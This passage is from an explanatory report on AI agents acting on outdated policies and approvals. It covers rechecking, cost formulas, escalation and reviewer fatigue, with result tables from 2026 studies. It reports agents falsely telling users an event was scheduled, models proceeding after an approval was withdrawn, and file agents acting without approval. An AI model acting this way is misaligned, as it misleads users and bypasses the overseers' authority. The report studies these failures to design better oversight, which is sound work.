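Step 2 discards the new policy because nobody has approved it yet. The old policy is then the highest version left, and the case never reaches a person.

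The proposed repair filters policies by the compliance team's own dates before it considers approval. If a newer version has arrived but awaits approval, the repair treats this as evidence that the old one is about to end and sends the affected cases to human review. The paper reports no test of this repair.

A designer would have to define "affected" narrowly. Applicants below the score threshold need the extra check under both versions, so the agents can keep handling them. The repair should also count only documents from the policy's owner. Otherwise, the unapproved draft about gift cards would send every gift-card question at the shop to a manager.

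Even a narrow version could leave some applicants worse off. The agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, while cases referred to a person took up to a week. The new policy might spare an applicant an extra check but make them wait several days for a reviewer. Alerting the person who approves documents would be quicker, since one approval would settle all the waiting cases.

### Rereading before acting

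Updating a policy promptly helps only if the agent checks it again. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing a permission after agents had read it. Some reversals allowed an action the old policy had forbidden, and others did the opposite.

| What the agents did | Actions that broke the current policy | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the policy they had read earlier | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
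| Reread the policy first | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Reread it, then had to pass a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The failure rate in the top row is 50% because, by design, half of the reversals withdrew a permission. It isn't an estimate of how often agents would break a policy in ordinary use. The effect of rereading is still clear. The version check stopped the one remaining violation but also blocked 37 permitted actions. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for deleting backups but not for refunds.

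The timing of the reread matters too. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let agents prepare an action under the old policy and then blocked it at the end. This prevented every violation, but the agents completed none of the 120 permitted actions, even when given an error message and a chance to correct their proposal. Agents that reread the policy before preparing the action completed all 120.

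The researchers built the reread into that test, but agents left to themselves often skip it, especially after earlier successes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had six models complete a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail program. They then changed one detail of the program without announcing it and set a similar task. For example, a calendar field called "attendees" became "guests". Agents that had used the old name often used it again. The calendar accepted the request but stored an event without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the event. After an earlier success, agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs.

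When the documentation contained the answer, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 46% of tasks, and telling them that the service had been updated raised this only to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when it appeared beside the request. The same sentence lowered success to 29% when it appeared in the agent's standing instructions, because agents followed it in the earlier task and then ignored it in the later one.

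Checking the stored result after each action also helped, although it took more than twice as many calls to the model. This check works for a calendar, where missing guests are visible, but not for a refund made under an outdated policy, which looks like any other refund in the shop's records.

The experiment concerned software tools, and most of its models were small or inexpensive. Other evidence also suggests that agents are poor judges of when to look again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup after a given delay or rely on its earlier result. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people's choices, where guessing would score 50%. In an experiment by Nakayashiki, which Xu and colleagues summarise, agents checked the source of an inherited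 restriction in 88.7% of cases when they could use four of their six actions for checks, but rarely when they could use two.

Having software do the lookup is therefore safer. The shop's refund tool can fetch the returns policy every time it runs, whether or not the model requests it.

### Approvals that go out of date

The facts can change while a person is deciding a case. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. One agent asks to spend another credit, and the request goes to a manager. While the manager is reading it, a second agent spends the last credit. If the manager then approves the request and the system carries it out, the team will have spent 11 credits.

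The system can check the budget again when the approval arrives. This prevents the overspend but wastes the manager's time, because the system must refuse what the manager has just approved. Alternatively, it can reserve the credit when it sends the request, so that the second agent can't spend it. In Peng and Wu's test, a competing request always arrived during the wait. Rechecking invalidated every pending approval, while reserving the credit preserved them all. However, reserving meant that the system refused competing requests before it knew whether the manager would say yes.

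While a request waits for a manager's decision, a company can reserve money or stock, but it can't stop a legislature from changing a law. It can keep changes to its own policies from affecting the request by promising to apply the version in force when the customer made it. Without that promise, the agent has to check the policy again after the manager answers.

A gap remains between that check and the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the service making the change should do the final check in the same indivisible step as the change. The service must find one complete justification, meaning a live approval for exactly this action, based on facts that still hold.

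Checking separately for a live approval and a current version can miss that the approval is for an older version. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, approves it again when the ticket moves to version 8, and then revokes the second approval. Both checks will pass because the first approval is still live and version 8 is current, even though no live approval covers version 8.

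Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Each of five models worked on tasks in which someone withdrew an approval, or changed a fact it depended on, partway through. The agents' instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows how often each model went ahead without valid authority:

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for looking up the status |
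|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some tasks. Without a signal, the agents could not discover some of the changes, so carelessness only partly explains the high numbers in that case. The status tool helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 tasks, far more than most other models.

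The notices worked much better here than in the experiment on changed tools. One likely reason is that these notices described the change, while the notice in the earlier experiment only said that the service had been updated and referred the agent to the documentation. A shop should therefore tell its agent "the return period is now 60 days for purchases from 1 April" rather than "the returns policy has changed".

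When the service itself checked the authority at the moment of the action, no unauthorised action went through. This result follows from the design, and it holds only for facts the service was designed to check. If nobody has recorded that a policy has ended, the service will still approve an action under it.

### How long a check stays good

The following rule is an illustration, with invented costs. Suppose a policy changes at random λ times a year on average, and someone last checked it t days ago. The chance that it has changed since then is

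p = 1 − e^(−λt/365).

If a policy changes about twice a year and was last checked 30 days ago, the probability p that it has changed since then is 1 − e^(−2×30/365), or about 15%. If following an outdated returns policy costs the shop $200, the expected loss is about $30, so a recheck is worth making if it costs less than that. This is the earlier test, p > c/M, except that p now grows with the time since the last check.

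| Possible step | Cost | Worth it for one refund after 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Software looks in the policy register | 1 cent | Yes |
| Someone asks the policy's owner | $5 | Yes |
| A manager reviews the whole case | $40 | No |

Solving the formula for t gives the time after which each step is worthwhile. For a single $200 decision, that is about five days for asking the owner and about 13 minutes for a register lookup. In practice, the refund tool should look in the register every time. In a busy shop, it makes sense to ask the owner more often than every five days, because one answer covers many customers.

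A register can miss changes. If it contains 95% of them, a lookup that finds nothing reduces the 15% chance of a change to about 0.9%. For a refund, the expected loss is then less than $2, and the agent can go ahead. For a deletion that could destroy $1 million worth of data, the expected loss is almost $9,000, so a $40 review is cheap. The review will help only if the reviewer asks someone who would know about the change, instead of reading the same register.

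Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, develop a fuller version of this calculation, in which facts can also change back. Let q be the chance that a stored fact is out of date, ℓ the loss from using it if it is, and g the gain forgone by ignoring it if it still holds. Learning the truth is then worth

min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}.

Checking a fact again has little value when it is almost certainly current or almost certainly outdated. If it is almost certainly outdated, the agent should stop using it without another check.

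Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world where paths closed and prices changed without notice. With no limit on checking, their selective agent spent 11.0% of its steps on rechecks. An agent that checked eagerly spent 70.7%, yet its success rate was 4.5 percentage points lower than that of a selective agent whose checks were capped. For company policies, a register lookup takes much less effort than travelling to a closed path, which favours checking more often. An agent that tries a closed path also learns at once that its information is wrong, whereas one that wrongly refuses a refund gets no error message.

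The simple rule's weakest assumption is that changes come at random. Many policies change on announced dates. On 30 June 2026, the AI Act's August deadline was much more likely to move than you would predict from its past rate of change, because the Parliament and the Council had already approved the postponement. An agent should therefore check again when a change has been announced, a newer version is awaiting approval, or a conflict is suspected, no matter how recently it last checked.

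### Recheck, qualify, pause or escalate

The right response depends on what the agent lacks and on what it is about to do:

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The source was current at the last check, but that check is too old | Recheck | The returns policy, before a refund |
| The status is still unknown after a check, and the user only wants information | Give a qualified answer | A 2023 travel policy that its owner has not confirmed |
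| A decision that will settle the matter is due soon, and waiting costs little | Pause | A new identity-check policy that someone will approve this afternoon |
| Two sources still conflict after a check, or the action is irreversible and the source's status is unconfirmed | Escalate | The manager's memo on sick notes, or an order to delete backups |

A qualified answer is not enough when the agent is about to act. A customer who reads that a policy is unconfirmed can ask someone else, but if the agent deletes a file by mistake, having logged a warning won't restore it.

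One request may need several of these responses. In a scenario from *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for deciding whether a company's agents are ready for use, a manager asks about an employee's leave request. The agent's search returns an outdated policy page, its memory contains an exception someone once made for a different employee, and a stricter rule applies where this employee works.

In Sure's solution, the system follows the current policy and the local rule and sets aside the outdated page. The old exception in the agent's memory does not apply to the new case. The agent gives the manager a narrower answer in approved wording and escalates only the request for an exception. The system also records how current each source was, why it excluded the old exception and why it escalated the request. Sure offers this as an illustration and reports no test of it.

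The scenario is a good model for dividing a request because the agent still answers the part it can settle. But it depends on the system already having a record of which page is outdated. If the status of both pages were unknown, the agent should ask the policy's owner which one applies before answering.

### What the person needs to see

A reviewer who sees only the proposed action may be unable to judge it, because the information needed may lie elsewhere (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). For example, "Refund $80 for a coat bought 40 days ago" is right under the 60-day policy but wrong under the 30-day one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

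For a conflict between sources, the reviewer needs both texts, their status, the unresolved point and the deadline. A message about the sick employee in the suburban store could contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Does this employee need a doctor's note for a two-day absence in December? |
| Handbook, January 2025 | Requires a note "only" for absences longer than three days. Current, checked in head office's register today |
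| Store manager's memo, November 2026 | Requires a note for every sick day in December. Not withdrawn, confirmed with the manager today |
| Unresolved point | The handbook does not say whether managers may set stricter rules |
| Deadline | 18 December, when payroll closes |
| If nobody answers by then | Pay the leave and settle the question of the note later |

The last row matters because letting a deadline pass also decides the case. The default should be whichever action the company can most easily correct. The message should go to head office, since the manager who wrote the memo can't decide the limits of a manager's authority.

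The reviewer should see the original passages, because a summary may leave out a word like "only". Any recommendation from the agent should come after the reviewer has formed a view. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before reaching their own.

The answer should state whether it applies only to this absence or to every store. If head office makes a general ruling, someone should add it to the handbook's record so that the agent doesn't ask again.

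### The cost of asking too often

Every escalation adds a wait. If the agents settle a share s of cases themselves in time L, and the rest also wait W for a person, the average time is

L + (1 − s)W.

In the identity-check system, about one case in five went to a person and took up to a week, which raised the average time by as much as 1.4 days. Sending two cases in five would raise it by as much as 2.8 days. The real increase would probably be larger, because the same reviewers would have twice as many cases and each case would wait longer.

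Reviewers may also start to approve requests by habit. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes an imaginary system that sends its reviewer so many requests that, by the three-hundredth harmless one, the reviewer is clicking "approve" without reading, and a dangerous request gets through. The reviewer of a second imaginary system gets only five requests and reads each one carefully.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask them. Under these rules, agents went further than they should have in 148 actions, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. In 80 of 290 incident reports about file-handling agents, the agent acted without a prompt. Some users chose this setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

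A long run of approvals is weak evidence that the agent no longer needs to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Experienced users still seem to pay attention, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that they approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often.

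A company can reduce the number of questions by grouping cases that depend on the same point. If the memo on sick notes affects forty employees, head office should receive one question instead of forty. The company should keep stronger warnings for actions that nobody can undo, as *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests.

The company can also measure whether its reviewers still read the messages they approve. It can occasionally send them test cases that rely on a rule known to be outdated, with the action disabled, and count how many they catch. If they approve most of these cases, the company should ask them fewer questions or improve the messages before relying on their approval for anything irreversible.
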